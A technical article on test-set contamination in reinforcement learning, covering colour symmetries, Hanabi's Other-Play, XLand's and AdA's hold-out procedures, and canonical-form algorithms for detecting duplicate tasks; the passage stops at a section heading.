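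A blue line appears in neither the red nor the green grid. When the maze held a blue line and a yellow gem, some agents took much longer to reach either object. The researchers also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three grids. One of these agents did worse than random play when both objects were lines in pure red, green or blue. These tests put two objects in the maze, so they are not exact recolourings of the training task, but they leave little reason to expect that an agent trained on yellow will cope with blue.

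Ramanauskas and Şimşek also report that agents responded differently to red and green lines when the game had its original textured backgrounds. They believe this happened because the textures are spread unevenly over the three grids, and the difference shrank when they used black backgrounds. When a generator treats colours unequally like this, swapping red and green on the objects but not the background changes how well the objects stand out, so the swap is only approximately a symmetry.

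Researchers can train agents to be less sensitive to appearance. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) found that altering the colours of training images improved generalisation in a modified version of CoinRun more than cropping them did. Raileanu and colleagues penalised the agent whenever transforming the image changed its action probabilities or its estimate of future reward. With the best of eight transformations for each game, the average test score over the 16 Procgen games was 38% higher than that of the standard method, and the average training score was 20% higher. This improvement suggests that ordinary agents do respond to such changes in the image. The eight transformations included crops as well as colour changes, so colour accounts for only part of the gain.

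### Colour conventions in Hanabi

In Hanabi, agents can depend on colours that the rules treat as interchangeable. Hanabi is a cooperative card game with five colours and five ranks. The players build one stack per colour in order of rank, for a maximum score of 25, and each player can see everyone's cards but their own. They share information through a limited supply of hints about the colour or rank of a partner's cards. The rules are the same for every colour, so any of the 5! = 120 rearrangements of the colours leaves the game unchanged (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022).

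Agents that train together can still give colours meanings that only they share. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. Another pair of agents might just as well use "red". If the pairs then swap partners, each agent faces a partner that uses the same convention with a different colour. When the other players count as part of the task, as they do in XLand, each agent is playing a recoloured version of the task it trained on.

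Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with SAD, a leading Hanabi method, using several network designs and random seeds. Each agent scored about 24 with its training partner, but the agents averaged only 2.5 when paired with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

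Their remedy, Other-Play, trains each agent to do well with a partner whose policy has been through a random relabelling. If J is the expected score of two policies together and φ is a relabelling drawn from the group of symmetries, training looks for the policies π¹ and π² that maximise the average of

J(π¹, φ(π²))

over all φ. In Hanabi this is easy to arrange. As *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes, one of the two players sees and acts in a randomly rearranged set of colours, which stays the same throughout an episode. A convention that gives "blue" a special meaning stops working, because the partner may see blue as green.

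Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game of ten levers, in which two strangers each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents that train together agree on one of the nine and get the full point, but strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine. Other-Play picks the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that players cannot confuse with another when the levers are relabelled.

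The Hanabi scores below are averages over the agents trained with each method. The prediction task is an extra exercise in which the agent learns to tell whether a card is playable.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, prediction task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

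Relabelling the colours raised the score with new partners from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely lowered it with familiar ones. The prediction task alone did slightly better, though, so colour symmetry does not fully explain the failures. Other-Play also leaves some private conventions in place. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card, which works however the colours are rearranged.

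The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading agent trained by ordinary self-play. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In the 20 comparisons between games with the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 and tied in two. The sample is small and the researchers call the results preliminary, but the results suggest that insensitivity to arbitrary labels is useful in its own right.

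Hanabi has equivalences besides relabelling. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) introduces a broader class of changes that preserve how well policies score but need not relabel the game. Agents trained to be compatible under 11 learned changes of this kind averaged 23.59 when the method paired them with transformed partners. The same problem now comes up with language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) makes the payoffs in a toy version of Hanabi symmetrical to create a coordination problem that the original lacks.

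### Testing invariance separately

These results are a reason to doubt the premise that a test should give no credit for solving recoloured tasks. If agents often fail when the colours change, an agent that succeeds has shown that its behaviour is invariant to colour, and discarding every recoloured task would lose this useful evidence.

The objection is correct that invariance deserves a test, but that test should be separate from the general test of new tasks. Success on a recoloured copy may only reflect memorisation. An agent that had memorised the route for seed 17 from its pattern of walls, and ignored colour, would solve the recoloured version perfectly but fail if the grid stayed the same and only the goal changed to blue. A useful test of invariance would therefore include the original task, a full recolouring, and a version with a different goal on the same grid, and the agent should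 solve all three. In a general test, recoloured copies would raise the average by an amount that depends on how many were included.

Rejecting training tasks that are recoloured copies of test tasks is the safer choice, even though an agent may not be able to transfer its solution from one to the other. If it can, leaving the copies in training inflates its test score. If it can't, the copies won't raise the score, and removing them does little harm. Researchers seldom know beforehand whether their agent can transfer solutions this way, and training methods that encourage invariance make agents that can more common.

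Holding out every version of a test task also removes little from training when the space of tasks is large. For 1,000 toy tasks, it removes at most 48,000 of the 218 million, or about 0.02%. In a small space, the choice of group matters more. If "a black pyramid is near a black sphere" is a test goal, applying the same rearrangement of colours to all objects removes three of the nine versions from training. Rearranging each object's colours separately removes all nine, so the agent never practises putting a pyramid near a sphere in any colour. A good score is then more impressive, but a bad one is harder to interpret, since the agent may have failed because the pair of shapes was unfamiliar rather than because it generalises badly overall.

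## How XLand kept its test tasks out of training

XLand's generator built training and test games from the same objects and relations. Stooke and colleagues chose a large group of recolourings, in which each shape changes colour separately. They also kept test worlds out of training, so that every test task would combine a new game with a new world.

### The parts of a task

An XLand task consists of a world, a game and the policies of the other players:

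task = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ))

Here w is the world, gᵢ is the goal of player i, and πᵢ is that player's policy. The agent is player 1, so its own policy is not part of the task.

The world is the complete starting state of a three-dimensional simulation, so every episode in the same world begins the same way. The generator fills a rectangular grid with tiles, mostly floors at one of six heights and ramps between them. It then adds movable objects and up to three players, and varies the lighting. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player from the world for three seconds. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of simulated time.

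The game gives each player a goal, which the other players cannot see. A player earns a reward of 1 on every step at which its goal is true, and nothing otherwise. Goals combine atomic predicates, which are simple statements about the simulation such as "I am holding the purple sphere". There are 212 of them, built from four relations:

| Relation | What it can connect | Predicates |
|---|---|---:|
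| Hold | A player and an object | 18 |
| Near | Two objects, or a player and an object | 54 |
| See | Two objects, a player and an object (in either direction), or one player and the other | 74 |
| On | An object or a player, and a floor of a given colour | 66 |

The objects are a cube, a pyramid and a sphere in each of three colours: black, purple and yellow. Worlds also contain slabs, but these aren't part of any goal. Stooke and colleagues write that there are five floor colours, but their list of predicates includes six, and the total comes to 212 only with six.

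A goal offers one or more options, with "or" between them. Each option is a set of predicates with "and" between them, and any predicate can have "not" in front of it. For example:

(I hold the purple sphere and I am near the yellow sphere) or (I see the opponent and the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere)

If a true predicate counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the reward at each step is

reward = maximum over the options of (minimum over the predicates in that option)

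The minimum is 1 only when everything in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option is true. Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" can be written in this form.

Test games have at most three options per goal, three predicates per option and six different predicates in all. These limits keep the games simple enough for a person to understand quickly. Stooke and colleagues prove that 200 predicates still allow more than 10^37 two-player games with different rewards, assuming that a player can make each predicate true independently of the others. They also estimate that worlds of nine by nine tiles have more than 10^16 possible layouts.

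### The hold-out procedure

Stooke and colleagues describe the procedure in a short appendix. It has five steps:

1. Build a set of games in which no two have the same rewards, even after a recolouring.
2. Split this set into test games and validation games.
3. Build a set of unique worlds and split it in the same way.
4. Pair games with worlds at random, within the test set and within the validation set.
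5. During training, reject any newly generated game that matches a test or validation game under some recolouring, and any newly generated world that matches a test or validation world.

Recoloured copies have to be removed before the split. Otherwise, a game could end up in the validation set and a recoloured copy of it in the test set. The last step, checking proposed tasks, has to run throughout training because the generator keeps proposing new ones. The agent trains on a proposed task only if the task passes this check and suits the agent's current ability.

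The test set contains 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The agent plays each pair with seven different co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. One co-player never moves and another acts at random. The other five are agents trained earlier in the project on simpler versions or parts of the evaluation tasks, such as games with a single predicate.

The validation set, which guided training and the choice of agents, contains 2,900 pairs. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, with the best agent of each generation helping to teach the next. In validation, the first generation faced only the motionless and random co-players, and each later generation also faced the best agent from every generation before it. These added co-players increased the number of validation tasks from 5,800 to 17,400.

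Co-players were the only part of a task that the researchers did not keep entirely separate. The motionless and random players appeared in training, validation and testing. They were the co-players in 3,356 test tasks, two-sevenths of the total. In the other 8,390, the agent played with a co-player it had not trained with.

### Working out the recolourings

Stooke and colleagues define a recolouring as a one-to-one exchange of object colours that is consistent across a goal. Each shape has its own exchange. Their worked example exchanges purple and yellow for spheres, exchanges black and yellow for cubes, and leaves pyramids alone, so black cubes become yellow while black spheres stay black. "Consistent" means only that every mention of a purple sphere, for example, changes in the same way throughout the game.

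Three colours have six arrangements, and there are three shapes, so the group has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 recolourings. A single exchange for all shapes would have given only six. The number of versions of a game is 216 divided by the number of recolourings that leave it unchanged:

| Game | Recolourings that change nothing | Versions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hide and Seek | 216 | 1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with spheres | 108 | 2 |
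| Both players want to hold the yellow sphere | 72 | 3 |
| Both players want the black pyramid near the purple sphere | 24 | 9 |
| Two colours of every shape have different roles | 1 | 216 |

Hide and Seek has no recoloured copies because its goals involve no objects. The seeker's goal is "I see the opponent", and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". Stooke and colleagues note that their program for making recoloured games can never produce a new game from Hide and Seek, so it stops after 100 attempts.

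In the rock-paper-scissors game, a player scores by holding a sphere, unless the opponent holds the sphere that beats it. Purple beats yellow, black beats purple, and yellow beats black. Shifting all three colours around this cycle leaves the game unchanged, while swapping any two reverses it. Every recolouring therefore produces either the original game or its reverse.

The recolouring check mattered because the XLand generator recoloured games on purpose. Stooke and colleagues wanted games with particular levels of competition between players, but random sampling almost never produced a fully competitive one. They searched for suitable games by making small changes to a random starting game, which took a lot of computation. Recolouring a suitable game preserves its level of competition, so they could make more games this way with little computation. They also built recolouring into the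 starting games by picking three predicates at random and recolouring them to get three more. A filter that removed only exact copies could easily have let through a recoloured version of a test game.

Simple games were especially likely to recur. In two-player games where each goal is a single predicate, with or without "not", each player has 424 possible goals, which gives 424 × 424 = 179,776 games. Counting games that differ only in colour as one leaves 23,344, by Burnside's formula. According to DeepMind's blog post *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games. If a tenth of those had single-predicate goals, there would be about three for each of the 23,344. Without the filter, many of the simplest test games would probably have appeared in training, in the same or different colours.

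These simple games made up a far larger share of the test set than of the whole game space, because Stooke and colleagues sampled games evenly across the possible numbers of options and predicates. In one experiment, they drew 500 tasks with single-predicate goals from the test set.

The filter removed very little variety from the training set. The test and validation sets together contain 4,578 pairs, so at most 4,578 games. Even if every game had 216 versions, the filter would exclude fewer than a million games out of more than 10^37.

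### Near-duplicates

In the main text, Stooke and colleagues write that they excluded validation games and worlds "within a certain distance from the test set". The appendix they cite for this mentions only collisions and gives no distance. The two descriptions agree if the distance was zero, but a larger distance would also have removed near-duplicates. For training tasks, both the main text and the appendix mention only collisions.

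The XLand team could have required a larger distance between training and test tasks, since it had already defined ways to measure distance between games and between worlds. The distance between two games was the reward-based distance between their goals, averaged over all players. The distance between two worlds was based on the heights of corresponding tiles.

A filter that rejects only collisions can miss very close relatives. Suppose that A to F are six predicates that can be true or false independently, and that a test goal is

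(A and B and C) or (D and E and F)

Suppose also that the generator proposes a training game in which the agent's goal is just "A and B and C" and the opponent's goal is unchanged. The six predicates have 64 combinations of true and false. The two goals give different rewards in seven of them, where D, E and F are all true but A, B and C are not all true. The distance between the goals is 7/64, or about 0.11, and the distance between the two-player games is half that.

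The training game would pass the filter, yet any behaviour that earns a reward in it would earn at least as much in the test game, given the same world and co-player. The agent would still have to recognise that the familiar solution applies, because its goal now contains a second option. This might be easy, since the agent's neural network processes each option separately as well as the goal as a whole.

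### Goals that the agent cannot see

The filter compares whole games, but an agent sees only its own goal. Two games can count as different because the opponents have different goals, even when this makes no difference to the agent.

This happens in every two-player test task with a motionless or random co-player. Such a co-player ignores its goal, the agent cannot see that goal, and the agent's reward does not depend on it. If a training game had the same goal for the agent and a different one for the co-player, only the world would be new at test time. For the simplest goals, there was almost certainly such a training game. Up to recolouring, there are 136 single-predicate goals, including those with "not", and the final agents played about 700,000 games. Longer goals are much less likely to repeat, since there are more than 10^18 goals with three options of three predicates.

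Opponents with trained policies do pursue their goals, so changing an opponent's goal can change the task a great deal. Seeking a player who is trying to hide is harder than seeking one who is looking for a purple cube. Stooke and colleagues make a related point about Hide and Seek. The complete game was absent from training, but agents did play games in which they had to see a player who had some goal other than hiding. The seeker's goal was therefore familiar, but an opponent trying to stay out of sight was new.

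A similar problem arises because Stooke and colleagues compare games player by player, matching player 1's goal in one game with player 1's goal in the other, and so on. In a three-player game, swapping the goals of players 2 and 3 leaves the agent, as player 1, with the same goal and the same pair of opponents' goals, but this comparison counts the result as a new game.

The researchers do seem to have exchanged players for another purpose, which was to calculate a game's balance. They measure a game's cooperativeness as the share of situations in which everyone earns a reward, out of those in which anyone does. Balance is the highest cooperativeness the game can reach by changing the colours of the objects in its goals. Hide and Seek has a cooperativeness of 0 because the seeker and the hider never score together. It has no objects to recolour, so its balance should also be 0, but the researchers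 give it as 1/3.

Swapping "me" and "opponent" in the hider's goal produces exactly this figure. Each player either sees the other or does not, so there are four situations. After the swap, both players score in one situation, only one player scores in two, and neither scores in the fourth. The balance calculation therefore seems to have included swapping players as well as colours. Stooke and colleagues mention only recolouring for the hold-out filter.

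### Rotated and reflected worlds

Stooke and colleagues count all eight orientations of a layout as one when they estimate the number of layouts, but they do not mention orientation when they describe how they rejected training worlds. If they rejected only exact copies of test worlds, a rotated or reflected copy could have appeared in training.

With 10^16 possible layouts, two unrelated worlds are unlikely to match by chance, but many of the worlds were related. Stooke and colleagues took most of their evaluation worlds from a collection they had saved while training an earlier agent to find an object. They built that collection by repeatedly altering worlds and keeping those the agent solved sometimes but not too often. They then reflected some of the saved worlds at random and moved the objects. They generated training worlds in a similar way, so a test world and a training world could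 have been mirror images of the same saved layout.

A rotated copy would be an exact duplicate in practice, because the agent sees the world from its player's point of view, and turning everything by 90 degrees, lighting included, leaves that view unchanged. A mirror image would help the agent less, because it would also have to swap left and right in its actions.

A test world could also differ from a training world only in the position of one cube, with every wall and ramp in the same place, because Stooke and colleagues define a world as the whole starting state, including the positions of objects and players. An agent that had learned its way around the training world would keep most of that advantage in the test world.

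DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps in about 4,000 worlds. At 900 steps per episode, this comes to roughly 55,000 episodes per world on average, which gave agents plenty of time to learn the terrain. A test world with the same terrain as a training world would therefore have been a poor test of whether agents could navigate unfamiliar terrain.

### The missing comparison

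Stooke and colleagues report no experiment that trained agents with and without the hold-out filter, so its effect on the reported scores is unknown. They also do not report how many games or worlds it rejected. They did test several other parts of their method by removing them, including the neural network's special treatment of goals and the selection of tasks of suitable difficulty. Removing only the task selection cut one measure of the agents' performance by about 65%.

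The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, and Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible even for a person. Some of those required the agent to make its opponent pick something up, for example. But an agent earns some reward if its goal is true for even a single step, so one that wanders about and tries things could do this in many new tasks without remembering any old ones. This makes it hard to guess how much the 95% figure would have changed if some test tasks had also appeared in training.

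### AdA and its pool of 25 billion tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, gives a simpler description of "held out". It introduces AdA, DeepMind's next XLand agent, which can attempt the same task several times and use what it learned from earlier attempts. Its environment, XLand 2.0, adds production rules, which make objects change when a condition is met. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent may have to discover some of these rules by experimenting.

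Each goal in XLand 2.0 is a single predicate, with or without "not". Most of the variety comes from the production rules, so a game now consists of the goals and the rules. Even with tight limits on the number of objects and rules, there are at least 10^40 possible tasks.

The team generated its tasks before training instead of during it. It made 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, which combine into a pool of 25 billion tasks. It also made a smaller pool of 200 million tasks from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. Agents of the same size scored higher on the test after training with the larger pool, especially on the tasks where they did worst. The larger pool helped a larger neural network more, which suggests that large networks are more prone to overfit a small pool.

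The AdA team drew 1,000 test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. It used rejection sampling, discarding any candidate whose game was in the training set. The test tasks also used world layouts kept out of training, so AdA, like the original XLand, held out games and worlds separately.

| | XLand | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | 11,746 | 1,000 |
| Source of training tasks | Generated during training | Generated in advance |
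| Test games kept out of training | Yes, under any recolouring | Yes, recolouring not mentioned |
| Test worlds kept out of training | Yes, as whole starting states | Yes, as layouts |

Holding out layouts is stricter than holding out whole starting states, because a layout still counts as the same one when its objects are moved. For games, AdA's rule may be looser. XLand 2.0 has four shapes and three colours, and three colours can be rearranged in six ways. If the colours can be rearranged separately for each shape, a game can have up to 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 versions, and a filter for exact copies would let the other versions through.

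The risk is probably smaller than in the original XLand. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes sampling each single-player game afresh, with a chain of one to four production rules and further rules that lead to dead ends. It does not describe making extra games by recolouring old ones. A game with many rules is unlikely to come up twice, even in different colours, but one with a short chain and few dead ends could.

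### Why a new pairing is a weaker test

If the AdA team had kept only 1,000 exact combinations of game and world out of training, from its pool of 25 billion, each test task would have been new only in the sense that the agent had never played that game in that world. The agent could still have played the same game in 49,999 other worlds, and 499,999 other games in the same world.

A rule like this excludes almost nothing. AdA's main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, and the shortest possible episode lasts 75 steps, so it could have played at most 1.3 billion episodes. Even if it never repeated a task, it would have seen only about 5% of the pool. Nearly all the combinations would have been new to it even if none had been held out.

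In the original XLand, a final-generation agent met 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds, which can form 2.8 billion pairs. DeepMind reports that the agent met only 3.4 million different tasks, or about 0.1% of that number. Testing it on new pairs of familiar games and worlds would have been much like measuring its score on the next tasks it met in training.

An agent could also do well on such a test by combining two things it had memorised. Suppose the test pairs a world where the agent has often played other games with a goal it has learned in other worlds, such as bringing a black pyramid to a yellow sphere. Each XLand world fixes where every object starts, so the agent may already know where to find the pyramid and sphere and which ramp lies between them, and would only have to recognise the world and the goal.

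New pairings of games and worlds are still worth testing, because a game and a world can together create a challenge that neither poses alone. Stooke and colleagues describe a player who can score by holding either a purple sphere or a yellow one. In an open room, it should go to the nearer sphere. If walls hide the spheres along the way, it has to remember the route. If the only sphere in sight is on a high floor, it may have to use another object to reach it. An agent that had only memorised a routine for this game would fail in some of these worlds.

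Testing an agent on new games in new worlds is more demanding, but it makes failures harder to explain. An agent that fails may have misunderstood the goal or got lost. Tests where only the game or only the world is new would help separate these causes.

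## Algorithms that find duplicate tasks

XLand's filter had to recognise a held-out game in as many as 216 different colourings. Stooke and colleagues do not give the algorithm. The most direct method would compare each new training game with every held-out game under every recolouring, which takes up to 4,578 × 216 = 988,848 comparisons per training game. A faster method converts each training game to a canonical form, a single description shared by all versions of the same task, and looks that up in a table of held-out tasks.

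### Trying every symmetry

If the group of symmetries is small, a program can apply each one, write out the result as text, and keep whichever text comes first alphabetically:

```
canonical(task):
    versions = [write(g(task)) for each symmetry g]
    return the alphabetically first of versions

held_out = {hash(canonical(t)) for each held-out task t}

accept(task):
    return hash(canonical(task)) is not in held_out
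```

Applying every transformation in the group to any task in an orbit gives the same set of versions, so all tasks in the orbit have the same canonical form. Tasks from different orbits have no versions in common, so their canonical forms differ.

Take a game with two predicates, in which player 1 wants to hold the yellow sphere and player 2 wants the purple sphere to be near the yellow sphere. The game mentions only spheres, so XLand's 216 recolourings reduce to the six arrangements of the sphere colours:

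| Black, purple and yellow become | Player 1's goal | Player 2's goal |
|---|---|---|
| black, purple, yellow | hold yellow | near purple yellow |
| purple, black, yellow | hold yellow | near black yellow |
| yellow, purple, black | hold black | near black purple |
| black, yellow, purple | hold purple | near purple yellow |
| purple, yellow, black | hold black | near black yellow |
| yellow, black, purple | hold purple | near black purple |

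The canonical form is "hold black, near black purple". If this game is in the test set, the filter rejects the training game "hold purple, near purple yellow", which has the same form. It accepts "hold purple, near black yellow", whose canonical form is "hold black, near purple yellow". In that game, player 2's goal does not involve player 1's sphere.

The table lists the two colours after "near" in alphabetical order because "near" works both ways. Without this step, the original game would have the canonical form "hold black, near purple black". The same game written as "hold yellow, near yellow purple" would become "hold black, near black purple", and the filter would miss the match. The program must reorder only relations that work both ways, since "I see the opponent" and "the opponent sees me" are different goals.

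A hash is a fixed-length number that a program computes from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash, but different texts can share one by accident. Suppose we check an XLand agent's 700,000 training games against 4,578 held-out games. With 32-bit hashes, we should expect about 0.75 accidental matches. With 64-bit hashes, the chance of even one is about one in six billion. Comparing the full texts whenever two hashes match prevents accidental matches from being counted as duplicates.

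This method transforms every training task once per symmetry. A program can avoid this by storing hashes of every transformed version of the held-out tasks in advance. For XLand, this takes at most 988,848 hashes, or about 8 megabytes at 64 bits each. The program then only has to write each training game in a standard form and look it up once.

Hashing task descriptions misses duplicates if the descriptions include details that do not matter. XLand's generator stretches the tiles of each world by random amounts and varies the direction, intensity and hue of the light. If the hash covered all these numbers, two worlds with the same terrain and objects would have different hashes when one had slightly bluer light. Rounding the numbers helps, but two nearly equal values can still round to different numbers.

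The method also becomes slow as the group grows. With ten colours instead of three, each shape would have 3,628,800 colour arrangements, and three shapes together would have about 4.8 × 10^19.

### Sudoku's canonical grids

Sudoku has a large group of symmetries, but programs can still find canonical forms quickly. A completed Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid in which every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. There are 6,670,903,752,021,072,936,960 such grids. Their symmetries combine four kinds of change:

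| Change | Number of ways |
|---|---:|
| Exchange the digits | 9! = 362,880 |
| Reorder the three bands of three rows, and the rows within each band | 6^4 = 1,296 |
| Reorder the columns in the same way | 6^4 = 1,296 |
| Exchange rows with columns, or leave them | 2 |

Multiplying these gives 1,218,998,108,160 symmetries. McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012), in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, needed one grid from each orbit to prove that no puzzle with only 16 starting digits has a unique solution. Ed Russell and Frazer Jarvis had already used Burnside's formula to count 5,472,730,538 orbits. An orbit contains about 1.2189 trillion grids on average, which is 99.995% of the number of symmetries. The average is this close because nearly all grids change under every symmetry except the one that does nothing. Only 560,151 orbits contain grids that another symmetry leaves unchanged.

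The usual canonical grid is the version that comes first when the rows are read as a single string of 81 digits. Its top row is always 123456789, so each arrangement of rows and columns determines how the digits must be exchanged. A program therefore has 3,359,232 arrangements to try, rather than a trillion versions.

Docs.rs' *sudoku 0.8.0*, a programming library, shortens the search further by finding the arrangement with the lowest top band and then sorting the other two bands. There are six possible top bands, counting the three that come from exchanging rows with columns. Each has six row orders and 1,296 column arrangements, for a total of 46,656 candidates, 1/72 of the previous number. Sorting then orders the remaining rows by their first digits. In an example from SudokuWiki's *Sudoku Min Lex*, the first column of a canonical grid reads 1, 4, 6, then 2, 7, 8, then 3, 5, 9. The digits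 rise within each band, and the bands are in order of their top digits.

Good programs cut the search further. One developer reports on GitHub that theirs handles more than 20,000 Sudokus a second on a laptop. It works on completed grids and on puzzles with exactly one solution, but the developer had no good method for puzzles with several solutions or none. A unique solution helps because the program can put the completed grid into canonical form and apply the same changes to the starting digits. If the completed grid has symmetries, the program must also choose between the different positions they give for the starting digits.

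McGuire and colleagues also checked that their catalogue of canonical grids was complete. They confirmed that every entry was in canonical form and that none appeared twice. Since the number of entries equalled the number of orbits from Burnside's formula, no canonical grid could be missing. The same check would work for a duplicate filter on a small generator. A correct program run on all 218,045,520 tasks of the toy generator, with its 48 symmetries, must produce exactly 4,544,145 distinct canonical forms.

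### Turning a task into a graph

When a symmetry group is too large to search one symmetry at a time, a program can represent the task as a graph that omits the names the symmetries exchange. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges. Vertices of different kinds have different "colours", which are unrelated to the colours of objects in the game. Two graphs are isomorphic if their vertices can be paired off so that the edges and vertex colours match.

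*Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2024) does this for planning problems, where a program must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The graph has a vertex for each object. A statement such as "car 1 is at the harbour" adds two linked vertices, one joined to the car and the other to the harbour. The colour of each added vertex records the relation and the object's position in the statement, so the graph can distinguish "a sees b" from "b sees a". The same graph also includes the goal, using separate relations such as "should be at".

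The choice of symmetries determines what the graph includes. For the goal "a black pyramid is near a purple sphere", if each shape can change colour separately, the graph has one pyramid vertex and one sphere vertex and omits their colours. Every version of the goal then has the same graph. If the same exchange of colours must apply to all shapes, the graph also has a vertex for each object colour, and each object is joined to the vertex for its colour. This gives two possible graphs, one where the pyramid and sphere share a colour vertex and one where they don't. They correspond to the two orbits that Burnside's formula gave for this goal.

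A canonical labelling numbers the vertices so that isomorphic graphs become identical. McKay and Piperno (2013), in *Practical graph isomorphism, II*, describe the method behind the leading programs, which alternates between sorting vertices into classes and singling one out:

```
refine(graph, classes):
    while two vertices in one class have different numbers
          of neighbours in some class:
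        split their class according to those numbers
    return classes

label(graph, classes):
    classes = refine(graph, classes)
    if every class contains one vertex:
        return the graph, numbered in the order of the classes
    X = the first class with more than one vertex
    results = [label(graph, classes with v split off from X)
               for each vertex v in X]
    return whichever of results comes first
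```

The program starts with one class for each vertex colour. It must order the classes without using the original vertex numbers, or two copies of a graph could receive different labellings.

The number of branches can grow quickly, so practical programs skip most of them. When two branches end in the same numbered graph, the program has found a symmetry, which it can use to rule out other branches. The program also drops a branch as soon as a partial comparison shows that the branch cannot contain the best result. McKay's program nauty was the first to use symmetries this way. McKay and Piperno found that nauty was generally fastest on small graphs, and that their newer program, Traces, was better on most of the difficult graph families.

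Some programs only test whether two given graphs are isomorphic. This can be faster than canonical labelling for a single pair, but it scales badly. Comparing every pair among 500,000 games takes about 125 billion tests, whereas canonical labelling takes 500,000 computations and a sort.

No known graph isomorphism test runs in polynomial time on all graphs. László Babai came close in 2016 with a test that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster. *Engineering a Fast Probabilistic Isomorphism Test* (2020) cites a later paper by Babai that extends the result to canonical forms. These limits matter little in practice because the graphs of ordinary game tasks are usually small enough for nauty. A more likely failure is a mistake in representing the task as a graph, such as leaving out a relation that affects the reward.

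### When a cheap fingerprint merges different tasks

The refinement step alone takes much less computation than the full search. Counting the vertices in each final class gives a Weisfeiler-Leman (also spelled Weisfeiler-Lehman) fingerprint, which a program can hash. Isomorphic graphs always have the same fingerprint, but some non-isomorphic graphs also share one.

Drexler and colleagues give an example from Ferry, a planning problem in which a boat carries cars between places. Two cars have different destinations. In the first state, each car is at its own destination, and in the second, each is at the other car's destination. Without the boat, the first state's graph consists of two rings of six vertices. Each ring runs from a car to the place where it is, then back to the car through the statement that it should be there. The second state's graph is a single ring of twelve vertices, which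 runs from car 1 to car 2's destination, then to car 2, then to car 1's destination and back to car 1.

In both graphs, every car and every place has one "is at" link and one "should be at" link. Refinement compares vertices only by their neighbours, so it sorts both graphs into six classes of two vertices and gives them the same fingerprint. The full method then singles out one car, which splits every class and fixes the order of all twelve vertices. The resulting numbered graphs differ because one has two rings and the other has one.

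A filter that used only the fingerprint would reject a training task that starts with the cars in the wrong places if a test task starts with them in the right places. These tasks are different, since the test task is already solved. This error removes useful training tasks, but it can't let a true duplicate through. A sensible filter would therefore accept a task immediately if its fingerprint is new, and compute the full canonical form only if the fingerprint matches a test task's.

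Drexler and colleagues searched for such errors in small versions of 18 planning problems. They found none in 11 of them, and in the other seven, errors were rare but could be serious. Satellite, where instruments in orbit must photograph targets, had 5,304 wrongly merged pairs among about 8 million different states. In Logistics, two states with the same fingerprint needed 2 and 8 actions to solve, because two packages had swapped trucks. Recording in the graph whether each part of the goal was already true removed all errors in Ferry but not in Logistics. A stronger version of the fingerprint, which classifies pairs of vertices, made no errors in any of the 18 problems.

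Some agents have the same weakness. A standard graph neural network, which computes a representation of each vertex using information from its neighbours, cannot distinguish two graphs with the same Weisfeiler-Leman fingerprint. An agent that used such a network to process these graphs would treat the two Ferry states alike, even though only one is solved.

### Symmetries in planning problems

Earlier planning programs mostly used symmetries to avoid searching the same possibilities twice. Drexler and colleagues used symmetries to remove duplicates from training data. They proved that isomorphic states need the same number of actions to solve, so a learning program can keep just one state from each set of isomorphic states.

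In Gripper, a robot with two hands moves n balls from one room to another. The number of states grows exponentially with n, but the balls are interchangeable, so only the robot's room, the number of balls in its hands and the number left in the first room matter. There are n + 1 ways to divide the remaining balls between the rooms if its hands are empty, n if it holds one ball and n − 1 if it holds two, which makes 3n in total. The robot can be in either room, so there are 6n different states.

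The savings varied widely between problems:

| Planning problem | Training states | After removing symmetric copies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stacking blocks to clear a given one | 30,540 | 86 |
| Gripper | 1,084 | 90 |
| Delivery | 411,720 | 3,346 |
| Visitall | 476,766 | 402,880 |

On the hardest block-stacking problem, removing duplicates cut learning time from about eight hours to three and added less than two minutes of preparation. On several easy problems, the preparation took more time than it saved.

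If a researcher split the 30,540 block-stacking states randomly between training and testing, nearly every test state would have a symmetric copy in training, because there are only 86 different states when symmetric copies are counted as one. Putting all states with the same canonical form on the same side of the split would prevent this.

### Comparing goals by their truth tables

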